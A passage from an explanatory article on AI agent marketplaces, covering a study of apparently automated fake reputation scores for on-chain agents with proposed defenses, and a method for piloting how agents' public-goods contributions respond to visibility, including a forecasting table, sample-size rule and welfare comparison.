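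A common funder doesn't prove fraud, since a company might set up accounts for many genuine users. But reviewers in the largest groups moved through long series of agents, reusing the same scores and labels, which looks automated. Among agents that also had unflagged scores, the flagged scores had raised the typical average by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

The study doesn't measure how much harm this did. There may have been little to steal, since the median agent on Base had received only 70 cents in payments, though that amount is still 259 times the cost of a false score.

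Xiong and colleagues recommend using a median instead of an average, limiting each reviewer's influence and requiring proof of a real transaction. These measures help, but a median fails if the attacker controls most of the reviewers. An owner can also create a real transaction by paying its own agent from another account, losing only the fees. Xiong and colleagues therefore also want to limit the influence of each owner or funder instead of each account. Identity binding would make this limit much more reliable, because an attacker can disguise the source of an account's money more easily than it can pass an identity check many times.

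### A test before switching visibility on

An operator can test how its agents respond before giving them access to real records. The test should use the same models, instructions and payoffs as the real system, because all three affect how agents reciprocate.

The operator would first record opening contributions, which agents make before seeing what the others give. It would then place each agent with scripted partners who give 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 of their 20 tokens, and fit a line to the agent's responses. If the line has intercept *a* and conditional-cooperation slope *s*, contributions should settle at *a* / (1 − *s*).

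| Average opening contribution | Fitted line | Settling point | Forecast if agents see the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 + 0.5 × others' average | 4 | Giving falls |
| 5 | 6 + 0.4 × others' average | 10 | Giving rises |
| 8 | 8 + 0 × others' average | 8 | No change |

The forecast will be wrong if agents don't respond linearly, like the models that gave most when their contribution decided the outcome. It also can't predict the extra effect of naming contributors, so the operator needs a pilot with two levels of visibility, such as group totals and named contributions. The operator should randomly assign whole groups to each version, because agents in the same group influence each other. Some groups in each version should include a scripted free rider that later returns under a new name, to test whether the identity system works.

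The number of groups matters more than the number of rounds. Suppose group averages have a standard deviation of 4 tokens and the operator wants to detect a difference of 3. By a standard rule of thumb, the operator needs 16 × (4/3)² ≈ 28 groups in each version for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. With 12 groups per version, the operator could reliably detect only differences of at least about 4.6 tokens.

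The final comparison should measure welfare, meaning the gains and losses of everyone affected, minus the cost of running and securing the records. In a ten-agent pool that returns 0.5 tokens to each agent for every token contributed, each contributed token adds 4 tokens to the group's combined earnings. If naming contributors raises giving by 1 token per agent, the group gains 40 tokens a round. When the agents are sellers, their higher earnings may come from customers paying more. If the agents earn $40 more because customers pay $60 more, visibility has made people worse off overall, even though the agents cooperate better.

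If the pilot doesn't show a clear gain in welfare, the operator should keep the lower level of visibility. The operator should also repeat the pilot after any major change to the agents' models or instructions, since either kind of change can alter both the opening contributions and the slope.
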